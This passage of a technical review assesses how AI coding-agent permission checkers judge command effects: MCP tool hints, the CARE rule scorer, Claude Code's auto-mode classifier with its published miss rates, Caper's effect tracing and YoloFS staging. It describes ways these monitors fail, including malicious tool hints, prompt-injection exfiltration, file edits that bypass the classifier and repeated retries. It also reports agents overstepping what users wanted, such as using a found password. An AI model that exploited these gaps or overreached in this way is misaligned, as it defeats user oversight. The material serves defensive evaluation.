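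$$\text{rd}(a) \land (\text{tag} \neq 0 \Rightarrow \text{wr}(a+8)).$$

This follows from the kernel's promise, and the user's proof shows that it does. Without step 2, the condition would be $\text{rd}(a) \land \text{wr}(a+8)$, which doesn't follow from the promise, so the user could not supply a valid proof and the kernel would refuse the program.

The proof is useful even if the supplier is dishonest. If someone alters the program afterwards, the kernel derives the condition from the altered version, and either the proof no longer matches that condition or the altered program is also safe. Necula and Lee applied the method to packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. The kernel checked each filter's proof once, in one to three milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further checks.

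This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the kernel never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. It rejects any program without a valid proof, including safe programs whose authors couldn't find one. Hierarchical templates for whole plans would be easier to check in the same way if the agent stated which action fills which role and the checker only had to confirm it.

The main practical difficulty is producing the proofs. The packet filters had no loops, but for a program with loops someone has to supply a condition that holds on every pass through the loop. Necula doubted that proving finished programs safe would scale to realistic sizes, and hoped compilers would generate the proofs as they translated the code.

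An agent's shell commands are even harder to check. A proof that `make clean` deletes nothing outside `build/` would need formal descriptions of `make`, the shell, `rm` and the file system, including its symbolic links. Even then, it would show only that the command follows the stated policy. A program that obeyed the kernel's policy on memory access, for example, could still compute the wrong answer.

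Weaker evidence may be good enough for everyday commands. `make -n clean` normally prints the recipe's commands instead of running them, which is enough to tell the two projects apart. The harness should run this command itself, since an agent could misreport the output. An agent's explanation of why a command is safe is much weaker evidence, because it is easy to produce and hard to check.

### Effects that the tool's author declares

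The cheapest evidence of all is a label. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A server offers the tools, and a client inside the harness calls them. As the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains, the server can attach four hints to each tool, and the client assumes the worst about any that are missing:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
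|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside entities, such as websites | True |

A client can approve read-only tools automatically and ask before calling `delete_file`. Reading a true-or-false value takes no noticeable time, and the tool's author usually knows what the tool does.

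The specification nevertheless requires clients to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The server that describes a tool also runs it, so a malicious server can declare a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. When the project was considering the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The project compromised by defining every declaration as a hint and letting each client decide how far to rely on it. The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of its documentation for programmers, is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about using tools on hints from untrusted servers.

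Hints are dangerous when they relax a check. A hostile server that falsely declares a tool destructive causes a needless prompt, but one that falsely declares it read-only leaves the user with no prompt at all. The blog therefore distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which have to be true, and leaves guarantees to sandboxes and network controls. A company that runs both the server and the client is in a better position because its developers have judged the tool's effects in advance, much as the author of an allow rule does.

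Even an accurate hint describes a tool rather than a particular call. A tool that runs any database query can read a table or delete it, so its author has to declare it destructive, and harmless queries then trigger approval prompts. Splitting it into one tool for reading and another for writing solves this, if the reading tool really can't write.

Accurate hints can also miss a risk that arises from using tools together. The blog cites what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile message, follow its instructions and send the private data to the attacker. Whether searching emails is safe therefore depends on what else the agent can do in the same session.

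Clients could use hints to track such combinations, for example by requiring approval for any outside message once the agent has read private data. This is Schneider's two-state monitor with hints as its source of information, and one false hint is enough to make it miss a combination. The four existing hints don't identify private data, though several proposals before the project would add hints that do. Many servers also supply no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

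### Which effects each technique covers

All five techniques could help with the database migration described earlier. A sandbox could limit the agent to a test copy of the database. A tool such as `rename_column(table, old, new)` would make the change to the table visible in the call, and a digest would ensure that the migration script that ran was the approved one. A proof could show that the migration changes no rows, and a hint could warn that the tool alters existing data. None of them would reveal that the billing service reads the old column at two in the morning, so the 28-minute search for dependent services would still be necessary.

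| Technique | Effects it covers | What it leaves open | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Writes and connections outside the boundary | Damage inside the boundary, and what the agent sends to approved servers | Whoever sets the boundary |
| Narrow tools with rules on arguments | Changes that the call states in full | Effects that depend on the state, and harm from several acceptable calls | The tool's developer and the policy's author |
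| Digest | None directly; it carries an earlier judgment over to the same code | Inputs, remote servers and any code outside the digest | The person who reads the code after each change |
| Proof | Whatever the formal policy covers, such as access to memory | Everything the policy omits | The supplier of the code |
| Declared effects | Broad kinds of effect, if the declaration is true | False declarations, differences between calls, and combinations of tools | The tool's author |

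## Tests of checkers that read only the text

A harness that uses none of these techniques has to infer a command's effects from its text. Researchers have tested how well fixed rules, language models and people do this. The share of dangerous commands caught ranges from about 14% to over 90%, partly because the testers chose very different commands.

### Scoring a command with fixed rules

*CARE*, published in July 2026, compares its checker for shell commands with nine others. The checker rewrites each command into a standard form and then gives it four scores between 0 and 1:

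- The program score comes from a lexicon of about 250 program names in nine risk classes. `ls` gets 0, `cp` 0.15, `curl` 0.40 and `bash` 0.60, and certain options raise the score.
- The path score is that of the riskiest file the command names. Reading an ordinary file in the system folder `/etc` scores 0.10 and writing to it scores 0.70.
- The pattern score comes from 139 rules that describe known dangerous commands, most of them taken from public catalogues of attack techniques.
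- The structure score covers features such as feeding a program's output straight into a shell, which then runs it.

The total is a weighted sum:

$$0.3\,s_{\text{program}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{path}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{pattern}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{structure}}$$

The checker allows a command with a total score below 0.15 and denies one with 0.35 or more. Between these thresholds, it denies the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough by itself, and otherwise sends it to a language model. In one of the paper's examples, an agent uses `rsync` to copy a build folder to another machine. The program score is 0.40 and the pattern score is 0.75, so the total is 0.12 + 0.225 = 0.345, just below the threshold for denial. The model reads the command and its scores and classifies the copy as harmless.

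The program score that *CARE* calls "semantic" comes from looking up the program's name, so `bash` gets 0.60 whatever script it runs. If no other score adds to the total, `bash build.sh` scores 0.18 and goes to the model, which isn't given the contents of `build.sh`. A program missing from the lexicon gets 0.35, which adds 0.105 to the total, so the checker allows it unless another score is above zero. The path score is 0 for reading or writing any file in the project folder, so it doesn't protect `src/`.

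### How good the rules are

The paper reports accuracy as an F1 score, which combines two shares. Recall, $R$, is the share of dangerous commands that the checker catches, and precision, $P$, is the share of its alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The main test used 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. CARE caught 167 of the dangerous commands and wrongly blocked three safe ones. Its recall was 75.9% and its precision was 98.2% (167 out of 170). Its F1, which is high only if recall and precision are both high, was 85.6%.

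| Checker | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | F1 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 hand-written patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 29.5% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer, the best of the other rule checkers | 57.3% | 0.3% | 72.6% | 0.02 ms |
| General language model, asked to classify the command | 67.3% | 11.3% | 73.1% | 46 ms |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 82.3% | 45.9% | 65.6% | 17 ms |
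| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, OpenAI's safety model | 30.0% | 1.8% | 45.2% | 460 ms |
| CARE without its language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 85.0% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 85.6% | 2.32 ms |

The three competing rule checkers took less than 3 milliseconds per command, but none had an F1 above 72.6%. The six language-model checkers took 17 to 460 milliseconds, and none had an F1 above 73.1%. CARE was fast because it used its model on only 23 of the 549 commands. The model reversed three wrong denials, too few to show statistically that it helped.

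The CARE checker barely affected how many harmless tasks an agent completed. Out of 300 tasks, the agent completed 57.0% with CARE and 57.3% with no checker.

However, 40% of the test commands were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and this inflates the F1 score. *CARE* gives figures for a stream of 10,000 commands, 1% of them dangerous. The checker would catch about 76 dangerous commands, miss 24 and block 90 safe ones. More than half of its alarms would be false, and its F1 score would be about 57%.

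The test also gives each command's text a single label, so it can't account for commands that are safe in one project and harmful in another. For example, it labels `pip install -r requirements.txt` safe, but this command installs the packages listed in a project's file, and its effect depends on what those packages contain. The 24% false-accept rate therefore leaves out the errors that the state-dependence proof shows are unavoidable.

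CARE did worse on commands from other sources. On three outside collections, its F1 ranged from 66% to 89%, and it blocked 8% to 13% of safe commands. On published exploits, the list of 22 patterns alone had an F1 of 81.5%, compared with 66.3% for CARE, because such exploits reuse stock commands that keywords match easily. Removing the lexicon's program score lowered CARE's F1 on the main test from 85.0% to 58.3%, so its accuracy depends on people continuing to classify programs.

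Lowering the allow threshold catches more dangerous commands but also blocks more safe ones. When the researchers lowered it from 0.15 to 0.10, CARE without its model caught 96.8% of dangerous commands but blocked 23.1% of safe ones. Every program missing from the lexicon scores at least 0.105, so the lower threshold blocks all of them. A checker that reads only a program's name can't tell which unfamiliar programs are dangerous, so it has to treat them all alike.

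### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to judge what an action will do, although its evidence is mostly text. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the mode in which Claude Code starts in a terminal. Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do actions that match the user's allow rules.
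2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for any `python` command, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier. Narrow rules remain active, so if a user has allowed `Bash(npm test)`, the project's test script still runs without the classifier checking it. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through in this way. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends all shell allow rules, but every shell command then has to wait for the classifier's decision.

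The classifier's instructions describe how to work out an action's effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges the script's contents. It treats a chain of commands joined by `&&` as one action. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logs or sending data to a service the user never named. Exceptions cover routine work, such as installing packages the project already lists.

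The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. A specific request overrides every built-in block rule except the one against sending private data outside. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which overwrites the shared copy's history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Users and administrators can add other rules that no request can override.

The classifier works in two stages to save computation. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the input and reasons before deciding. This second reading takes less computation than a fresh one because the harness can reuse most of the processing from the first.

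When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A false rejection therefore usually requires one more attempt by the agent and none of the user's time.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions when it launched auto mode. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user wanted, for example by using a password it found. Employees had refused these actions at the time or someone had flagged them later. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised.

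| Set of actions | What the rate counts | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False rejects | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False accepts | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | False accepts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false rejects, but it also cleared some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, raising the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic chose this balance for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, and says auto mode should not replace careful review of important systems.

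The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 overeager actions. It corresponds to about nine misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The set is small because someone has to notice an overeager action in a real session before anyone can record it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the force push or deletion as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), which doesn't mention a force push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

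More information about effects would not have prevented these misses, because the classifier had already identified the effects. It had to judge whether the user's request authorized the action, a judgment that a full plan review also requires. Text is the right evidence for this question because the request is text, but an ambiguous request may not contain the answer.

Anthropic also varied what the classifier could see. Adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read and included the agent's justifications. A version that saw only tool calls had the lowest false-accept rate, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested. Including the user's messages therefore reduces false rejects, though the classifier can misread them as consent.

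### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in April 2026 for *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts about four tasks: deleting old `git` branches, cancelling jobs on shared computers, restarting faulty services and deleting old files from cloud storage. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered and how much was at stake.

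Fixed rules determined which targets each prompt authorised. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" did not authorise the agent to cancel a colleague's job for the same ticket. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in a container with imitation versions of the usual programs. It attempted 253 actions that changed something, and another Claude model labelled each one using the rules. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

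| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 93 file edits, which skip the classifier | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| 160 actions the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The file edits made up 36.8% of the actions. The agent often couldn't find the program for cancelling a job or deleting a file, so it edited the list where the imitation system kept its jobs or files, such as `jobs.json`. The classifier checks a command that cancels a colleague's job, but not an edit that deletes the job's line from the list, although the effect is the same. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to evade the check and simply used whatever tool was available.

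The test's design exaggerates this gap for some kinds of work. In the imitation system, removing a line from a file in the project folder deletes the stored object, but a real cloud service wouldn't respond to an edit on the user's machine. The gap is more realistic for projects whose files control live systems, such as settings files that a server loads automatically. Auto mode's second tier rests on the assumption that people can review edits before they take effect, which may not be true in such projects.

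Even without the file edits, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions. It did worst when the prompt named a single target, with an overall false-accept rate of 94.4%, compared with 77.6% for the broadest prompts. Part of that difference comes from the mix of chores at each level. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to the breadth of a command and doesn't check who owns the target. The agent usually has to look up who owns a target, and Anthropic withholds tool output from the classifier.

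The classifier blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, including both actions it should have blocked and actions it should have allowed. From the low-stakes to the high-stakes prompts, its false-accept rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, and its false-reject rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Over the whole test, the agent finished 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

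### Why 81% and 17% are not comparable

Both figures are shares of dangerous actions that auto mode allowed, but the dangerous actions were very different. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from real sessions in which somebody had noticed a problem. Ji and colleagues placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones with similar names, and counted any action on a forbidden target as unsafe. Anthropic's method probably leaves out subtle overreach, which people are less likely to notice, whereas the stress test consists almost entirely of it.

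A simple example shows how one classifier could produce both rates. Suppose it misses 70% of subtle overreach and 5% of obvious overreach. Its false-accept rate is 70% on a set that contains only subtle cases. On a set that is 18% subtle and 82% obvious, the rate is

$$0.18 \times 70\% + 0.82 \times 5\% \approx 17\%.$$

The 81% figure also includes file edits that never reached the classifier, so 70.3% is the fairer measure of the classifier. It comes from one model, four artificial tasks and one run of each prompt. Ji and colleagues warn against applying it to ordinary use.

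Neither number measures the chance that a particular user will suffer harm, which also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. But the stress test does show that auto mode handles requests badly when the agent has to choose among similar targets and the facts that distinguish them appear only in tool output.

### People reading the same text

A user who answers permission prompts also has to guess an action's effect from text. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

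The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The results pair up as follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person would have prevented only six of auto mode's 116 misses. Testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

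The study has several limits:

- Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study.
- The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than someone whose source code is at risk. They did know that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what.
- The planted commands were clearly dangerous. The study therefore measured whether people read the prompt, and didn't test commands such as `make clean`, where reading the text is not enough.
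- It measured only false accepts. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

These limits can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%, and the decline over a session fits the 97% approval rate in real use. When reviewers approve 86% of dangerous commands, $h$, the harm left after a review in the earlier cost formulas, is almost as large as the harm with no review. But the study doesn't show that auto mode does better than someone who reads each command carefully. Anthropic said in March that for such a person, switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards.

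### Adding facts about the project

After the launch, Anthropic began giving the classifier a few facts about the project, including its `git` status and whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted destination. The classifier can therefore give different verdicts on identical commands. By default, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its address or the conversation suggests otherwise. If the agent looks up a repository's visibility with a command, the output doesn't reach the classifier. The user can instead state the visibility in a message, or an administrator can describe the company's repositories, storage and servers in ordinary prose, which the classifier reads along with its rules.

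Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the effect of such changes in a two-week project with Anthropic. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared those that got past the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding facts about the project and rules about handling data. Apollo tested the new version with additional attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

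The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the false-accept rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the specific cases Apollo had shared. But Anthropic made the changes to the facts and to the rules at the same time, so the test can't separate their effects. Anthropic reported no false-reject rate for the new version, which may also have blocked more harmless work.

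The 7% isn't comparable with the 17% or the 81% either, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points. Wu and colleagues' tests of auto mode are also hard to compare with these, because they used a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier.

### Willison's objection

On the day auto mode came out, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that protections against prompt injection can't be trusted if they rely on AI, because an AI model may give different answers to the same question. He prefers a sandbox that limits access to files and network connections deterministically, so the same action always gets the same result. He also pointed out that the default exceptions let an agent install the packages a project lists, even if an attacker has tampered with one of them.

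The objection about packages would also apply to a deterministic check. A text rule that allows `pip install -r requirements.txt` always allows it, which is wrong whenever a package is malicious.

Consistency does matter when an agent can try again. Suppose that a classifier wrongly accepts a dangerous action 7% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is

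$$1 - 0.93^k,$$

which is about 20% for three attempts and 77% for twenty. Auto mode's limits of three blocks in a row and twenty per session therefore do a good deal of the protecting. In practice the attempts aren't independent, since a model usually repeats its verdict on the same text, and this lowers the risk from simple repetition.

The evidence from *CARE* is mixed. In one test, a language model wrote 600 commands from requests to do harm. With no checker, 74.8% ran successfully. CARE without its language model reduced this to 37.3%, but adding the model raised it to 52.5%, because the model cleared commands that the fixed rules had flagged. The paper suggests that it cleared them because the same model had written them. But on commands that use ordinary programs to get around security limits, a language model asked to classify each command had an F1 of 83.6%, compared with 68.9% for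 CARE.

Anthropic's strongest evidence about prompt injection comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company it commissioned. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because ten runs of one scenario provide less information than ten different scenarios.

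The same test's results for a competing product, OpenAI's Codex, are a better measure of what an automatic reviewer can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time when Codex ran with full access and 5.8% when it ran with automatic review. That is a drop of about 70%, though any other limits in that mode may have contributed. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and did not test either company's own browser safeguards, so the rates may differ under other conditions.

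Willison wrote in August that he accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but he noted that 11% of the planted commands got through and asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that auto mode usually failed to stop.

A sandbox would not replace the classifier for every kind of harm, though. A sandbox that lets the agent reach a server it needs for its work would not stop it from deleting a colleague's branch there. Preventing that requires a judgment about what the user wanted. The case for a sandbox is stronger against prompt injection, because a fixed limit on connections holds even if the attacker has fooled both the agent and the classifier.

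## Tests of checkers that are shown what the command did

Caper, a method from Wu and colleagues, runs a command first and then judges a record of its effects. Their tests compare it with several of the text checkers already described and measure how much time and money the observation takes.

### How Caper handles one command

The agent works inside a container with no network connection. Whenever it proposes a shell command, Caper goes through five steps:

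1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there under `strace`, a program that records system calls. These are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. The agent doesn't get the output yet.
3. It condenses the recording into an effects report of at most 8 kilobytes.
4. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna in the tests, reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the effects report, then allows or blocks the command.
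5. If the model allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try a safer method.

An allowed command runs only once, so the container keeps exactly the changes that the model judged. If a trial run were followed by a separate real run, a file could change between the two.

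On SABER, one of the two benchmarks in the tests, the median recording is 62.5 kilobytes, mostly routine activity that any program produces as it starts. The median effects report is 0.9 kilobytes. Caper keeps lasting changes to files, attempts to use the network, and output that the agent would read. For a small text file, it includes the changed lines. For output and network attempts, it adds the files that the same process read beforehand, because the process may have output or sent their contents. It also keeps every read of a password file or private key it recognises, and counts the events it omitted.

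In one task, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and whose name suggests that it checks dependencies. The effects report showed that the script read `.env`, where projects often keep passwords, and then tried to reach three outside addresses, neither of which is apparent from the command's text. It changed no files. The model blocked the command because a dependency check doesn't need to read `.env` or reach those addresses.

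### Dangerous tasks with safe twins

According to the state-dependence proof, a checker that reads only the command must treat it the same way wherever it runs. Wu and colleagues built an experiment around this, using 13 small projects from the tests of Zhong and colleagues. In each project, a user makes an ordinary request, such as deploying a website to a test folder, and names the tool to run. In the dangerous version, the tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. In the safe version, the tool only does the job. The request, the command and every other file are the same in both versions.

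The researchers packaged the tools in four ways: a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a longer chain of scripts, and a compiled program without its source code. This gave 102 dangerous tasks and 102 twins. A program checked the final files to determine whether a task had ended in harm, so the score doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

This benchmark pairs every dangerous command with a harmless counterpart, so a checker can't do well by blocking everything, as it could on a benchmark made only of attacks.

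| Checker | Dangerous command blocked | Same command blocked in the twin | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 71.6% |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, a safety model | 0% | 0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% | 62.7% |
| TS-Guard, the safety model from *ToolSafe* | 8.8% | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% |
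| YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes | Never blocks | Never blocks | 35.3% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 62.7% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% |

For the five text checkers, the first two columns are almost equal, as expected from the proof. These checkers could not tell a dangerous project from its twin, and differed only in how often they blocked both. Caper's first two columns are 83 points apart. The auto mode figures again come from tests with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, not from the product as sold.

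More harm occurred with TS-Guard than with no checker. TS-Guard blocked 39% of all commands but few of the harmful ones, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting a tool before running it.

The 1.0% false-block rate reflects one blocked twin out of 102, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 5.3%. The rate counts only blocks of the command that starts the tool. Caper blocked something in 107 of the 204 tasks, and the dangerous commands and the one twin account for at most 87 of those. In at least 20 tasks, then, it blocked only other commands, which the rate excludes.

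### Results on SABER

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has 716 tasks built around three kinds of hazard. In some, the project contains hidden instructions from an attacker. In others, a reasonable request invites a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database to fix one table. In the rest, the request sounds fine, but notes or settings in the project show that it would be dangerous. The scoring rules search the agent's commands and recorded changes for harmful patterns, and a language model can add violations but not cancel them.

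Wu and colleagues tested Caper and six other systems on the 682 tasks that need only a shell, using their corrected version of the scoring rules. Caper left harm in 6.7% of tasks, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the others. Caper's own developers made the corrections, but Caper also had the lowest rate under the original rules, leaving harm in 9.0% of tasks compared with 16.0% for the next best system.

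The choice of model behind the agent affected the rate of harm more than any checker did. With no approval step, the agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks when it ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, the model used in all the comparisons, and in 52.7% when it ran on DeepSeek-V3.2.

Less harm did not come with more finished work. The last column below is the remainder after the other three. In SABER's scheme, this remainder consists of failures and needless refusals.

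| | Harm | Finished safely | Justified refusal or question | Neither finished nor justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 9.1% | About 14% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 18.3% | About 23% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 14.1% | About 11% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 19.1% | About 26% |

Compared with no approval, Caper lowered harm by 13 points and raised the last column by about 12. Most of the net gain came from tasks that ended unfinished instead of causing damage. That is usually an improvement, since a person can finish an incomplete task more easily than restore a deleted database. But Caper also blocked 23.7% of all commands on SABER and at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. SABER has no safe twins, so it is unknown how many of those blocks were false rejects.

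Caper improved most on auto mode where the command concealed its effect. In tasks about tampering with code, the rate of harm was 2.6% with Caper and 17.5% with auto mode, and in tasks about leaks it was 4.3% and 18.5%. In tasks about destroying data, it was 14.3% with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode. The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense. The text of a command that deletes records often shows that it does so, and watching it run doesn't answer the difficult question of whether the user wanted the deletion.

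### Which information made the difference

To find out what the effects report contributes, Wu and colleagues gave the same approving model different combinations of information on the twin benchmark.

| What the approving model read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The command and the full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted from the code | 3.9% | 61.8% |
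| The same, with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, with observed effects but no changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| The command and its observed effects, no conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

When the model saw only the command, it decided by how the command looked. It blocked every twin whose command was `./run.sh` or `./tool`, but only 3 of the 52 whose command was `make go`. Showing it the full conversation prevented harm but also led it to block more twins.

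Harm remained in 4 tasks when the checker was shown predicted effects and in 8 when it was shown observed ones, a difference that could be chance. The difference was much clearer on the twins, where the checker blocked 63 with predicted effects and one with observed effects.

The checker did best when it saw the observed effects without the conversation. In this benchmark, the damage always falls on a file that the request doesn't mention, so the effects alone are almost enough to judge the command. A fixed criterion such as "deletes or overwrites no existing source file" might do nearly as well without a model. Real users sometimes ask for files to be deleted, and then the checker needs to see the request.

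The level of detail in the effects report also matters. When the report left out the changed lines, the model missed 10 harmful tasks that overwrote a file, up from 3, because it could see only that the file's size had changed. Deletions were as easy to spot as before. For a database, the report may show only a change in size. In one task, `make migrate` also dropped three tables, and the model blocked it because the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. File size would not reveal a migration that overwrote customers' addresses with others of the same length.

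Seeing the observed effects of commands cut a weaker approving model's false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm was 33.3% with them and 25.5% without them. Without them, the model blocked so many commands that it also stopped some harmful ones, and it let some of that harm through once it had a reason to trust most commands. A checker that sees a command's effects therefore still needs a capable model to judge them.

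### What observation costs

Caper adds about half a second to an allowed command. The snapshot takes 347 milliseconds, two scans of the project's files take 134, and tracing and clean-up take the rest. Caper adds about 1.5 seconds to a blocked command, because restoring the snapshot takes nearly a second.

The approving model took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision with the effects report and 3.3 without it. One decision in twenty took more than 6.4 seconds with the report and more than 11.4 without, so the report may speed up hard cases. At about ten decisions per task, a user waits roughly 38 seconds.

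Cost followed a similar pattern. Model calls cost $0.006 per task with no approval step, $0.017 with an approver but no effects report, and $0.019 with Caper, which gives the same approver the report. The approver therefore roughly tripled the cost, and the effects report raised the total by about another 9%.

These figures count against the claim that checking effects costs nearly as much as reviewing the plan, at least for effects inside one container. In the earlier illustration, a reviewer spent seven minutes out of ten predicting what a plan would do. Here, running the command replaces the prediction and takes half a second, about a seventh of the whole check. Put into the earlier formula, with $e = 3.7$ seconds and the 76% of SABER commands that Caper allowed as $a$, the check saves time whenever a person would need more than

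$$\frac{3.7}{0.76} \approx 5 \text{ seconds}$$

to review a command, assuming that a person reviews each blocked one. Wu and colleagues did not measure a full plan review, though, in which a model or person would also weigh the purpose of the whole plan and its alternatives.

The low overhead depends on the setting. The projects are small, and scanning a repository with a million files would take longer than 67 milliseconds. The effects also appear while the command is running, and they stay in the container, where a snapshot can capture them.

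The database migration from the earlier example lacks the last two properties. Caper could easily check the renamed column in a test copy, but the services that depend on it would still have to be found. The claim about cost is therefore no weaker for downstream consequences.

### Staging changes until the user accepts them

YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues presented at the operating systems conference SOSP 2026, also observes effects but leaves the judgment to the agent and the user. It sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent writes to a file, YoloFS stores the new contents separately, and if the agent deletes a file, YoloFS records the deletion and hides the file from the agent. The real files don't change until the user reviews the accumulated changes and commits them, which the agent can't do itself.

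After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another method. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS also has permission rules for paths. When a program tries to access an undecided path, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user which file it is trying to read or write. The user can turn their answer into a lasting rule.

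Older staging systems stack a new layer of files for each snapshot, and every search for a file must go through the stack. YoloFS keeps one map of the current state in memory and the history in a separate journal, so old snapshots don't slow down ordinary work. Its read and write speeds were within 2% of those of a standard Linux file system. In a test that built the Linux kernel and edited its code, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

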